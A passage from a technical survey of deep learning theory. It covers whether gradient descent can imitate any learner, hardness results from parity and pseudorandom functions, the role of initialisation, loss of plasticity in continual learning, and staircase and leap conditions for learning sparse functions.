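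It starts with a model that uses one gradient step to measure how often a given label and a given property occur together in a batch. Let the labels y be 0 or 1, and let Φ(x) be 1 if the input x has the property and 0 otherwise. The model is N(x) = 1 − wΦ(x), starting at w = 0, with loss ½(N(x) − y)². It initially outputs 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 can produce a gradient. After one step of size 1, w equals the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and the property. A similar model that initially outputs 0 does the same for examples with label 1.

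This fraction is always a multiple of 1/b. If the error is less than 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. Such counts can lead to a single example. Suppose that b = 4 and that each example consists of a label and three input bits:

1. In the first batch, three of the four examples have the label 1. The procedure chooses label 1 with probability 3/4, and let us say that it does.
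2. In a fresh batch, two examples have the label 1, one with x₁ = 0 and one with x₁ = 1. The procedure chooses between them with equal probability, and the result is x₁ = 0.
3. In the next batch, only one example has the label 1 and x₁ = 0. Among examples that match this description, the count with x₂ = 1 is one and the count with x₃ = 1 is zero. The example is therefore (0, 1, 0) with the label 1.

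The average number of batches this takes is at most proportional to d. The recovered example has the same distribution as an ordinary random example, so the network can pass it to Gaussian elimination or any other learner.

Each extra bit of precision doubles the limit on the batch size b. For this to work, b must be below 32 with 8 bits and below 8,192 with 16 bits. These figures are only a rough guide to real hardware, because computers usually store numbers in formats with finer steps near zero.

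Gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples can also imitate any learner that uses m examples, provided ρ is below 1/(8m). The negative result is much weaker here than for fresh batches. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it applies only when m exceeds the number of weights times the number of steps, divided by ρ². With a million weights, a million steps and ρ = 0.001, that means more than 10¹⁸ examples. It is an open question whether full-batch gradient descent can imitate every learner at a fixed precision.

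Abbe and colleagues warn against using these results to explain why deep learning succeeds, because the networks need "an extremely particular initialization". The activation function matters less. They use one made of five straight pieces, but ordinary ReLUs would also work if some of the weights were kept fixed during training. They also cite a proof by Malach and others that even a mild condition on the initialization, requiring the untrained network's output to be close to zero, can significantly change what gradient descent can learn.

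### Finding a learning program at random

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022), Goel, Kakade and colleagues replaced the built-in algorithm with random weights. Random weights would almost never form a circuit for Gaussian elimination, because the circuit grows with the amount of data. But a program for elimination is short and its length does not depend on d, so the chance of generating it at random does not shrink as d grows.

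Their network lays out the training examples on a grid and repeatedly applies the same small five-layer network to every 3 × 3 patch. This can carry out any program because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes its data only near one position at each step. Each repetition corresponds to one step of the machine. The small network's weights encode the program. They are the same at every position and in every repetition, so their number depends only on s, the number of internal states the program uses.

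A separate memory layer holds the examples. It has about d weights per example, so the "constant" number of parameters refers only to the shared weights. SGD trains only the memory, which starts at zero. While storing examples, the network outputs 0 and passes the gradient to one row of the memory at a time. With squared loss, the i-th step therefore writes the products yx₁, …, yx_d and the label y of the i-th example into row i, all multiplied by the step size.

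The shared weights are random draws from a finite set of values, and training never changes them. If they happen to encode a good learning program, the network labels new inputs as accurately as that program would. The procedure makes many attempts with new random weights and uses a separate set of examples to select the most accurate result. Goel and colleagues proved that, for any program with s states, each attempt does at least as well as the program with probability at least

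s^(−c·s²)

for some constant c. Because this does not depend on d, the number of attempts does not grow with d either, and the total time is polynomial.

The number of attempts needed is still astronomical. Goel and colleagues call their constants "much too large to be practical" and don't estimate them, but their description of the algorithm allows a rough calculation. The shared layers are 100s wide, which gives about three million shared weights for a program with only ten states. If each weight can take ten values and only one combination works, an attempt succeeds with probability 10^(−3,000,000). Many combinations may work, but not nearly enough to make the search feasible.

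Unlike Abbe and Sandon's network, this one starts from random weights, but random search finds the learning program and SGD only copies the data into memory. An older method, which runs every short program on the training data and keeps the best, gives the same guarantee without a neural network. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that gradient descent itself discovers good algorithms. Goel and colleagues suggest that the computation needed for the search could at least be spread over many tasks, because shared weights that do well on several parity problems, for example, should also work on new ones.

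### Tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn

A training run with polynomially many weights and steps is a polynomial-time algorithm. So if every efficient algorithm fails on a task, SGD must fail too, whatever the network, starting weights or batch size.

Cryptography provides such tasks if one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most modern encryption depends on them. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a family of pseudorandom functions, each with a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips.

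So no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples. Suppose an efficient learner could predict a pseudorandom function with 60% accuracy. We could train it on labels from an unknown source and test it on 10,000 new inputs. If the labels were coin flips, its accuracy would almost always be between 48% and 52%. A result near 60% would therefore show that the labels came from the pseudorandom function, but no efficient test can distinguish that function's labels from coin flips.

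As with hidden parity, the difficulty is in finding the key, not in the size of the network or the amount of data. A short program that contains the key can compute the function, so a network of polynomial size can represent it. If the key has 128 bits and each label is a single bit, about 140 examples are normally enough to rule out every wrong key. But trying keys one by one could take 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

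Abbe and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no single network can learn every function that is quick to compute. As with parity, the difficulty disappears if the designer knows the function in advance.

Hidden parity with some wrong labels may be another task that no efficient algorithm can learn. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability 10%. The true set S still agrees with about 90% of the examples and every other set with about half, so a few hundred examples are enough to identify S when d = 100. But elimination needs about d correct equations. A random selection of 100 examples is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, so for d = 100 we can keep trying until elimination works. For d = 1,000, the probability that a selection of 1,000 examples is free of errors is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Some encryption schemes rely on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can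 solve this problem. The universality theorem holds despite small errors in the weight updates, but it does not help with wrong labels, because a network that imitates elimination fails on them just as elimination does.

If the target can be any function at all, even unlimited computing power is not enough. With d = 3, there are eight possible inputs and 256 ways to label them with +1 or −1. After a learner has seen the labels of five inputs, eight functions remain possible. At each unseen input, four of them have the value +1 and four have −1, so any prediction is right for exactly half of them. In general, a learner that has seen n different inputs and remembers their labels has an average accuracy, over all functions and all inputs, of

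½ + n/2^(d+1)

With d = 100 and a trillion examples, this exceeds ½ by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

Furman and colleagues conclude that an explanation of deep learning's success cannot be sufficient if it would work equally well for arbitrary targets. Practical tasks must have some property that the hardest tasks lack.

The table below shows which kinds of learner can master each task. In every case, the learner receives only polynomially many examples.

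| Task | Efficient statistical query algorithm | Any efficient algorithm, and so SGD from a specially built start | Learner with unlimited computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a fixed number of hidden inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden parity, all labels correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden parity, 10% of labels wrong | No | No known method | Yes |
| Pseudorandom function with a hidden key | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions exist | Yes |
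| Arbitrary function | No | No | No |

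## How much do the starting weights matter?

The specially built networks that can learn hidden parity start from weights that already contain a learning algorithm. With ordinary random weights, the choice of distribution can also determine whether training succeeds. The clearest example is the parity of all d inputs, where there is no hidden set to find. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can learn this function in polynomial time if each starting weight in that layer is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the weights come from a normal distribution instead, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

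Neither distribution depends on the task, so both count as random initialisation under the general claim. The statistical query bounds do not explain the difference, because they concern a family of possible targets rather than a single known one.

### Why weights of +1 and −1 work

Take a hidden unit whose weights w₁, …, w_d are all +1 or −1. Each product wⱼxⱼ is then +1 or −1 too. If m of these products are −1, the weighted sum w·x is d − 2m, and multiplying all the products together gives (−1)ᵐ. Therefore

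x₁x₂…x_d = (w₁w₂…w_d) × (−1)^((d − w·x)/2)

The first factor on the right is a sign that depends only on the weights. The second depends on the remainder when we divide w·x by 4. Each unit's weighted sum therefore determines the parity of the inputs, up to a known sign.

For example, let d = 4 and w = (+1, −1, +1, +1), so the product of the weights is −1. The parity of x is −1 if the weighted sum is 4, 0 or −4, and +1 if the sum is 2 or −2. The input (−1, −1, +1, +1) has a weighted sum of −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, and its parity is +1.

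A ReLU's output correlates with the parity even though a ReLU does not compute remainders. With four inputs, the sum w·x is 4 for one of the 16 possible inputs, 2 for four of them, and zero or negative for the rest. The average of the ReLU's output times (−1)^((4 − w·x)/2) is therefore (4 − 4 × 2)/16 = −¼. For larger even d, this average has size about 0.4/√d, which is 0.04 for d = 100.

Gradient descent can use the correlation between each random unit and the parity. In the simplest version of the proof, the output weights start at zero, and training changes only them. The loss is the correlation loss −yN(x), which is lower when the output agrees with the label. One step on the population gradient makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the parity. A single unit may still push the output the wrong way on some inputs, but on average the units push it the right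 way. With about d⁴ ReLU units (ignoring constants), the network gives the right answer on all 2ᵈ inputs with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ᵈ over the random start. If the activation function is a ReLU capped at 5, about d² units are enough. SGD also succeeds with any batch size, in polynomially many steps.

With Gaussian weights, flipping input j changes the sum by 2wⱼ, a different amount for each input. The sums for inputs with even and odd numbers of −1s are then closely mixed, so the ReLU's output hardly correlates with the parity.

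Abbe and colleagues proved that learning from the ±1 start still works if we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order 1/d to each weight. The noise in all d weights typically shifts the weighted sum by order 1/√d, far less than the gap of 2 between adjacent possible values. Once the standard deviation exceeds some constant, noisy gradient descent fails, as it does from a purely Gaussian start. The theory does not establish what happens between these two noise levels.

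Their experiments used a larger network with three hidden layers, all trained by SGD with the hinge loss. With 50 inputs, accuracy fell as the noise in the starting weights grew, though the network still learned something at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. With 100 to 200 inputs, it learned nothing at those noise levels.

The network did not learn when the researchers drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or set a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero, either. These starts failed because flipping an input with weight 2 changes the sum by 4, which leaves the remainder the same, and flipping an input with weight 0 doesn't change the sum at all. The ±1 start happens to suit this one function. It gave no clear advantage on parities of three or five inputs out of 50, where the hard part is finding which inputs matter.

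### Gradient alignment

To prove that the Gaussian start fails, Abbe and colleagues measure how much the first gradient depends on the target. Let Γ_f(θ) be the population gradient at weights θ when the labels come from the target f, and let Γ_r(θ) be the population gradient when the labels are coin flips. The gradient alignment is

GAL = E‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²

where E is the average over the random starting weights. If it is tiny, the first step is almost the same as it would be if there were nothing to learn.

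A small difference at the start could still grow during training. The proof rules this out for the correlation loss, because coin-flip labels make the average gradient of that loss exactly zero. Noisy gradient descent on such labels only adds random noise to the starting weights. Suppose that the alignment is at most ε at the start, and remains so after we add any amount of Gaussian noise up to the total from T training steps. The theorem then gives

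probability of a correct answer ≤ ½ + T√ε/(2τ)

where τ is the size of the noise in each gradient. With ε = 10⁻³⁰, τ = 0.001 and a million steps, the network can beat guessing by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The alignment between a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights and the full parity shrinks exponentially with d, as does its alignment with the parity of any set of at least half the inputs. Changing the number of units, the number of steps or the learning rate does not help unless one of them is exponentially large.

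The general theorem does not require a family of targets. It holds for any function with labels +1 and −1, any input distribution, and any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units. Its main restriction is that it assumes the correlation loss, which few people use in practice. For the hinge loss, there are only calculations on a single unit with up to 30 inputs. In these, the alignment fell like a power of 1/d with ±1 starting weights and faster than any power of 1/d with Gaussian starting weights. A few steps of training on random labels did not raise the alignment.

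### Any large parity is hard from a Gaussian start

Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result with explicit constants, for any single set S of k inputs. They use the correlation loss, averaged over all inputs, which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. The network has n hidden ReLU units. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ supplies the starting weights and also perturbs every step. If d is at least 30 and

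k ≥ 72 × max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}

then after T steps of size η the loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) × e^(−k/18)

The proof depends on the correlation between the parity and whether a hidden unit is active. The square of this correlation, averaged over Gaussian weights, depends on the probability that the unit is active on both of two random inputs, x and x′. That probability depends only on x·x′/d, so we can write it as a power series in x·x′/d. A term with a power below k involves fewer than k input positions, so it misses at least one member of S. Flipping the missing input reverses the parity and leaves the term unchanged, so the term contributes nothing to the average. Only the powers from k upwards remain, and they are tiny because x·x′/d is usually close to zero. The average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). If all the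 weights have the same size, the correlation can reach order 1/√k, which is why the result does not extend to weights initialised at ±1.

The theorem's constants are so large that, with 2,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it applies only if k is at least 995. In experiments, networks fail on parities with only a few dozen inputs. The theorem shows how learning gets harder as k grows, but it does not cover the sizes at which people first notice the difficulty. For squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir have a proof only for a network with a single ReLU unit, but they conjecture that SGD also fails on a very broad class of networks.

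### The symmetry argument

For parities of intermediate size, an older argument shows that knowing S in advance is no help unless somebody builds that knowledge into the network. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, consider a fully connected network whose first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution. Every ordering of these weights is equally likely. If we reorder the inputs of the target function, training therefore succeeds exactly as often as before. A network that can learn the parity of the first 50 of 100 inputs can learn the parity of any 50, and there are about 10²⁹ such sets. The difficulty of a hidden set thus carries over to a known one. (Pozdnyakov's theorem on the Möbius function uses the same idea with rotations.)

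If the distribution of the weights is also symmetric around zero, the same reasoning covers flipping the signs of inputs. Let C be the largest average squared correlation that any one function can have with all the reordered and sign-flipped copies of the target. For a parity of k inputs, C is one divided by the number of sets of size k. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent beats the constant answer 0 by at least ε in mean squared error with probability at most

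ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε

Training clips the network's gradients at a limit R and adds noise of size τ at each step. For 50 inputs out of 100, with ηR = 1, τ = 0.001, ε = 0.001 and a million steps, this probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The argument does not show that the full parity is hard to learn. Reordering the inputs leaves the full parity unchanged, and flipping their signs can only multiply it by −1, so C is 1. The argument could not have shown this anyway, because a network with ±1 starting weights has both symmetries and still learns the full parity.

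When each input is +1 or −1, the symmetry argument gives an exact condition for learning from independent, symmetric starting weights. Noisy gradient descent can, from some such start, do noticeably better than always answering 0 if and only if the target correlates noticeably with a parity of very few inputs or of nearly all of them. "Very few" means a number that stays bounded as d grows, and "noticeably" means by at least one over a polynomial in d. One hidden layer is enough, so extra depth makes no further functions learnable in this weak sense.

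Symmetry can also show that SGD fails on individual target functions, which theorems about averages do not cover. One example is the sum of the inputs modulo 8, with Gaussian noise added to the labels. Because of the sign-flip symmetry, a network that learns this function could also learn s₁x₁ + … + s_dx_d modulo 8 for unknown signs s₁, …, s_d. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that such a network would solve the problem of learning parities from noisy labels. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, SGD on a fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights cannot learn the sum modulo 8 to high accuracy in polynomial time, although a one-line program can compute it.

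All of these proofs require the inputs to have the same distribution after the reordering or sign flip. Photographs do not meet this condition, because an image with shuffled pixels no longer looks like a photograph.

### Weights left over from earlier tasks

When training moves on to a new task, the weights from the old one become the starting weights. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such weights are a worse start than fresh ones. One experiment turned 60,000 images of handwritten digits into 800 tasks by rearranging the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. By the symmetry argument, a fully connected network with fresh random weights learns all these tasks equally easily. A network that kept its weights from task to task got better at first and then steadily worse. Networks with 100 units per layer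 declined most, but even those with 10,000 got somewhat worse over 150 tasks.

The researchers call this decline "loss of plasticity". They measured how well the network learned the current task, not how much it remembered of earlier ones, so the decline is different from forgetting.

A harder test used pairs of ImageNet categories, such as cats and houses. For each pair, a convolutional network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Its accuracy reached 88% on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it had fallen to about the level of a linear network or below, whatever the step size.

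Dohare and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network with shortcut connections on 100 categories of small photographs, adding five categories at a time and keeping the old ones in the training data. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. The network that kept its weights was more accurate at first, but its advantage was gone after 40 categories. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

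The decline can occur even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labels. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the training data keeps changing because the robot's behaviour changes.

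### Restarting the least useful units

In the declining networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical, and in the robot's network the weights kept growing. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent does not undo such damage because units stuck on a flat part of the activation function get no gradient, and identical units get identical gradients, so they stay identical.

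Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few units new random incoming weights during training. It rates each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At intervals, it redraws the lowest-rated unit's incoming weights from the original starting distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output. A grace period protects the new unit from immediate replacement. In the experiment with 100 categories, the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. It also gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs.

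Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. On the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights, with no randomness beyond that of SGD, kept accuracy rising for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty alone worked less well with the robot, because it made the weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking. Adam and normalisation, which fix other training problems, made the loss of plasticity worse.

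Other remedies also act on the size of the weights or their distance from the start. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) pulls each weight towards its starting value instead of towards zero. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) scales the weights down a little at each step, which avoids the loss of learned information caused by restarting the whole network. *FIRE* (2026) notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity, which some recent methods exploit.

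Part of the effect may come from how researchers test for it. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that standard tests switch tasks abruptly. When they instead blended each task into the next, for example by averaging the old and new versions of an image or by mixing examples from both tasks, networks stayed plastic for much longer. They argue that a slow change moves the minimum of the loss only slightly at a time, so gradient descent can follow it.

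Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn without abrupt changes in their training data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent individual words) on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. For most sizes, earlier training helped at first, much as pretraining does, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

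Larger models held out longer. If P is the number of weights, the decline began after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

language periods. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating this rule, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The effect was much milder than in the image experiments, and differences between the languages often obscured it. Growing weights, inactive units and malfunctioning attention layers (the parts of the model that combine information from different words) all appeared in some models, but none of them consistently tracked the decline.

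## Which functions are learned step by step, and how long do they take?

Gradient descent can find a small hidden set S, but not one that contains about half of the inputs. Training time depends on how many inputs the network has to discover at once, and on whether simpler parts of the target function reveal some of them first.

### Sparse parities

A parity function is sparse if S is small compared with d. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network designs, including ordinary networks with 10 to 1,000 ReLU units, single units with a wave-shaped activation function, and networks that multiply k weighted sums. They combined each design with three distributions of starting weights, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024.

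For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs (20%) reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps, at the best of four learning rates. A 20% success rate is enough in practice, because the chance that 20 fresh starts all fail is only about 1%. Transformers and networks with only k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the parity, were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 examples. Transformers also needed the Adam optimiser.

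The number of steps was at most about

c × d^(αk)

where c and α are small constants that depend on the design. Nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured functions of few inputs, yet training was much faster when k was small. A statistical query algorithm needs on the order of dᵏ queries, so SGD came fairly close to the best that such a method can do. Gaussian elimination is still far faster for large k. The power law also broke down as d grew. On larger problems, the exponent increased, so the experiments with up to 30 inputs probably understate the cost of sparse parities with hundreds of inputs.

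### Progress during the plateau

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. SGD does not seem to find S by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any other, so among many runs a few should finish almost at once. Barak and colleagues saw no such early finishes in a million runs.

Other observations count against random search. Runs that started from the same weights but used different random examples finished at similar times, so luck in the examples mattered little. Widening the network did not keep shortening training, although doubling the number of searchers should halve the time a random search takes. A search through all possible weights should also take time that grows exponentially with d, but SGD's training time grew like a power of d.

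Some quantities inside the network change steadily during the plateau. For example, Barak and colleagues found that the largest distance any first-layer weight had moved from its starting value rose gradually while the loss and accuracy barely changed. They also found that this distance behaved differently when the labels were random.

The progress comes from a small difference between the gradients for inputs inside and outside S. Suppose a single ReLU unit has weights that are all 1 and the loss is −yN(x). The gradient for weight i is then minus the average of yxᵢ, counting only the input vectors x with a majority of +1s, because the unit is active only on those. If i belongs to S, xᵢ cancels one factor of the label, so yxᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 members. If i is outside S, yxᵢ is the parity of k + 1 inputs.

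A majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer inputs. For even k and odd d, the gradients for the inputs in S are therefore (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as those for the other inputs. With d = 31 and k = 4, their sizes are about 0.0025 and 0.0003. A unit of this kind cannot represent the parity, but we can identify S from its gradient by averaging over a few million examples.

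Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can learn any sparse parity with an even number of inputs. The network starts from weights of +1 and −1, and its width grows roughly as 2ᵏ. Each batch has on the order of dᵏ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is enough for a single step to reveal S. Later steps train only the output weights.

The proof does not cover small batches or normally distributed starting weights, although both worked in the experiments. For small d, exact calculations show gaps of similar size with other starting weights. With small batches, SGD has to build up the signal over many steps while the weights move and change the gradient. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift is why the exponent grows on larger problems.

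They also analysed a model in which the length of the plateau can be calculated. The network divides the d inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one member of S, then computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the sums together. With the same loss as before, the population gradient is zero for every weight outside S. If the k weights for the members of S all start at 1, they stay equal, and their value v grows at the rate vᵏ⁻¹.

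With d = 400 and k = 4, the rate is v³, so in the limit of small steps

v = 1/√(1 − 2t)

which becomes infinite at time t = ½. Each block also contains 99 irrelevant weights. If these have size 1, their sum typically has size 10 and hides the effect of v for most of the run. Accuracy reaches 51% only when v is about 4.9, after 96% of the total time. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the accuracy depends on how they compare with the noise from all the others.

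Not every network has a plateau. In wide networks with polynomial activation functions, the error fell steadily from the start.

### Staircase functions

In a pure parity, no subset of S reveals anything about the label. Other target functions have simpler parts that can guide training to the harder ones. Compare the function x₁x₂x₃ with the function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both functions depend on three unknown inputs out of d and contain the product of all three. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) showed that networks learn the longer function, called a staircase, much more easily.

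The reason is visible in the gradient of a single hidden unit. Suppose its output weight is 1, its incoming weights w start at zero, and the network's output is still close to zero. With squared loss, weight i then grows at the rate

E[y xᵢ σ′(w·x)]

where y is the label and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Let σ′(z) be 1 + z + z²/2, which is enough while the weights are small. When the staircase is the target, the weights grow one after another:

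1. The label correlates with x₁, so w₁ grows at rate 1 and equals t at time t.
2. The label does not correlate with x₂. But yx₂ contains the term x₁, and the slope now contains w₁x₁. These two correlate, so w₂ grows at the rate w₁ = t and reaches t²/2.
3. The product yx₃ contains x₁x₂, and the squared part of the slope contains w₁w₂x₁x₂. So w₃ grows at the rate w₁w₂ = t³/2 and reaches t⁴/8.

These are the leading terms for small t. The weights for the other d − 3 inputs stay at zero on average. Each term the unit learns provides a gradient for the next one.

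When the target function is x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₁ grows at the rate w₂w₃, w₂ at the rate w₁w₃ and w₃ at the rate w₁w₂. If all three weights start at zero, none of them moves. Ordinary random weights are typically about 1/√d in size, so the rates are about 1/d. Averaging over n examples leaves noise of order 1/√n, so detecting a signal of size 1/d takes on the order of d² examples.

Abbe and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition. Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each one contains at most one input that has not appeared before. A product does not have to contain all the inputs of the one before it, so x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃ and x₄ both appear for the first time in the last product.

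They proved that a network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has the property. The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss and using each example only once. The number of relevant inputs stays fixed while d grows. If the target lacks the property, the weights on its undiscovered inputs stay close to zero, and the error stays above some positive constant.

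The property is also nearly sufficient, since a suitable network learns the function for almost every choice of the coefficients. The exceptions that Abbe and colleagues found are symmetrical functions such as

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

This function stays the same if we swap input 1 with input 2 and input 3 with input 4. In a very large network, each unit therefore gives inputs 1 and 2 equal weights throughout training. The network cannot represent x₁x₃ without an equal amount of x₂x₃, which is not in the target. Small changes to the coefficients can remove the obstacle. In a simulation, training stalled on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ but succeeded when the first three coefficients were 1, 0.99 and 1.01.

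Methods that only learn weights for fixed features, such as networks in the near-linear regime, do not benefit from a staircase. If the longest product has k inputs, they need on the order of dᵏ examples whether or not the shorter products are present.

Abbe and colleagues also tested what happens when stairs are missing, in a network with d = 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which lacks the product of two inputs, SGD got past the gap after about d² = 10,000 examples. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which lacks two stairs, it took about d^2.7, or 250,000. Because d was 100 in both cases, these figures show that larger gaps take more examples, but not how the number of examples grows with d.

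### The leap

The same researchers later proposed a measure of how large the gaps are. In Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), *SGD learning on neural networks*, the leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, when the products are in the best possible order. Functions with the merged-staircase property have a leap of 1. A parity of k inputs has a leap of k, because all of its inputs appear at once. The function

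x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇

has a leap of 4, since its last product adds inputs 4 to 7. Without the middle product, the leap would be 6.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of SGD steps, each using one new example, is of order

d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

up to logarithmic factors. Each step calculates a gradient over d inputs for every hidden unit, so the total time is of order d^max(Leap, 2) for networks of fixed width and depth. The conjecture concerns fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction, targets with a fixed number of relevant inputs, and squared loss. It allows for exceptional coefficients, such as those of the symmetrical functions.

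The table gives the conjectured numbers for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for methods with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 10¹² |

The omitted constants can be large. With d = 50, a network took up to 5,000 steps of 100 examples each to learn the inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Large constants may also explain why the earlier experiments with missing stairs needed more examples than the conjecture suggests. The two functions in those experiments have leaps of 2 and 3, so the conjecture gives d and d² steps.

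A function with several leaps produces several plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 inputs. The network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the next two products in roughly d³ steps each, and the last in roughly d⁴. These times fit the conjecture, since the products add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. During each plateau, the weights stay near a saddle point while SGD slowly finds the next group of inputs, and then the loss falls quickly. The longest plateau accounts for most of the total time.

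Only part of the conjecture has a proof. The proof, by Abbe and colleagues, covers networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs, and certain sums in which each product contains the previous one. It also relies on a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. In that setting, the network picks up the inputs group by group, and the largest leap determines the total time. The proof gives the expected length for each shorter plateau only if the leaps increase and the step size changes during training.

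They also proved that, when inputs are +1 or −1, learners that can only measure correlations with the label need at least on the order of d^Leap operations. This lower bound matches the conjectured time, but it does not strictly apply to SGD on single examples.

The leap measures the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs, but learning the function of those inputs can be hard too. Suppose P inputs matter and the target is

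x₁ + 2x₂ + … + Px_P + (the parity of a known half of these inputs)

The leap is 1, because each of the first P terms adds one input and the parity adds none. The network can identify the relevant inputs from those terms and distinguish them by their coefficients. But it must still learn to compute a parity of P/2 inputs, which may be hard if P is large, so the conjecture keeps P fixed. The number of examples given by the 2022 paper's proof technique for staircases also contains the factor e^(e^P), which is about 5 × 10²³ for P = 4.

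Depth can help with this second task. With normally distributed inputs, a network with one hidden layer quickly found the inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but struggled to fit the function, while a five-layer network with shortcut connections fitted it faster. The shallow network can easily represent the function, and Abbe and colleagues leave open why the two networks differed.

### Gaussian inputs

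When inputs follow a normal distribution, a target can also contain powers of a single input. The basic functions are now the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another. Each new input counts towards the leap according to its degree, so z³ − 3z has a leap of 3 even though it depends on only one input.

The simplest targets depend on x only through one weighted sum z = u·x, where the direction u is unknown. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the information exponent for these targets in 2021. It is the lowest degree, above zero, of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with the target. The function z³ has an information exponent of 1, because the average of z³ × z is 3. For z³ − 3z, that average is 3 − 3 = 0, and the information exponent is 3. Abbe and colleagues explain that SGD on fresh examples needs about d^max(k − 1, 1) steps when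 the information exponent is k. Unlike the leap, the information exponent describes only the start of training and doesn't account for later plateaus.

In practice, a five-layer network trained on z³ − 3z with d = 500 stayed on a plateau. Adding the term z to the target removed the plateau.

### Reusing examples

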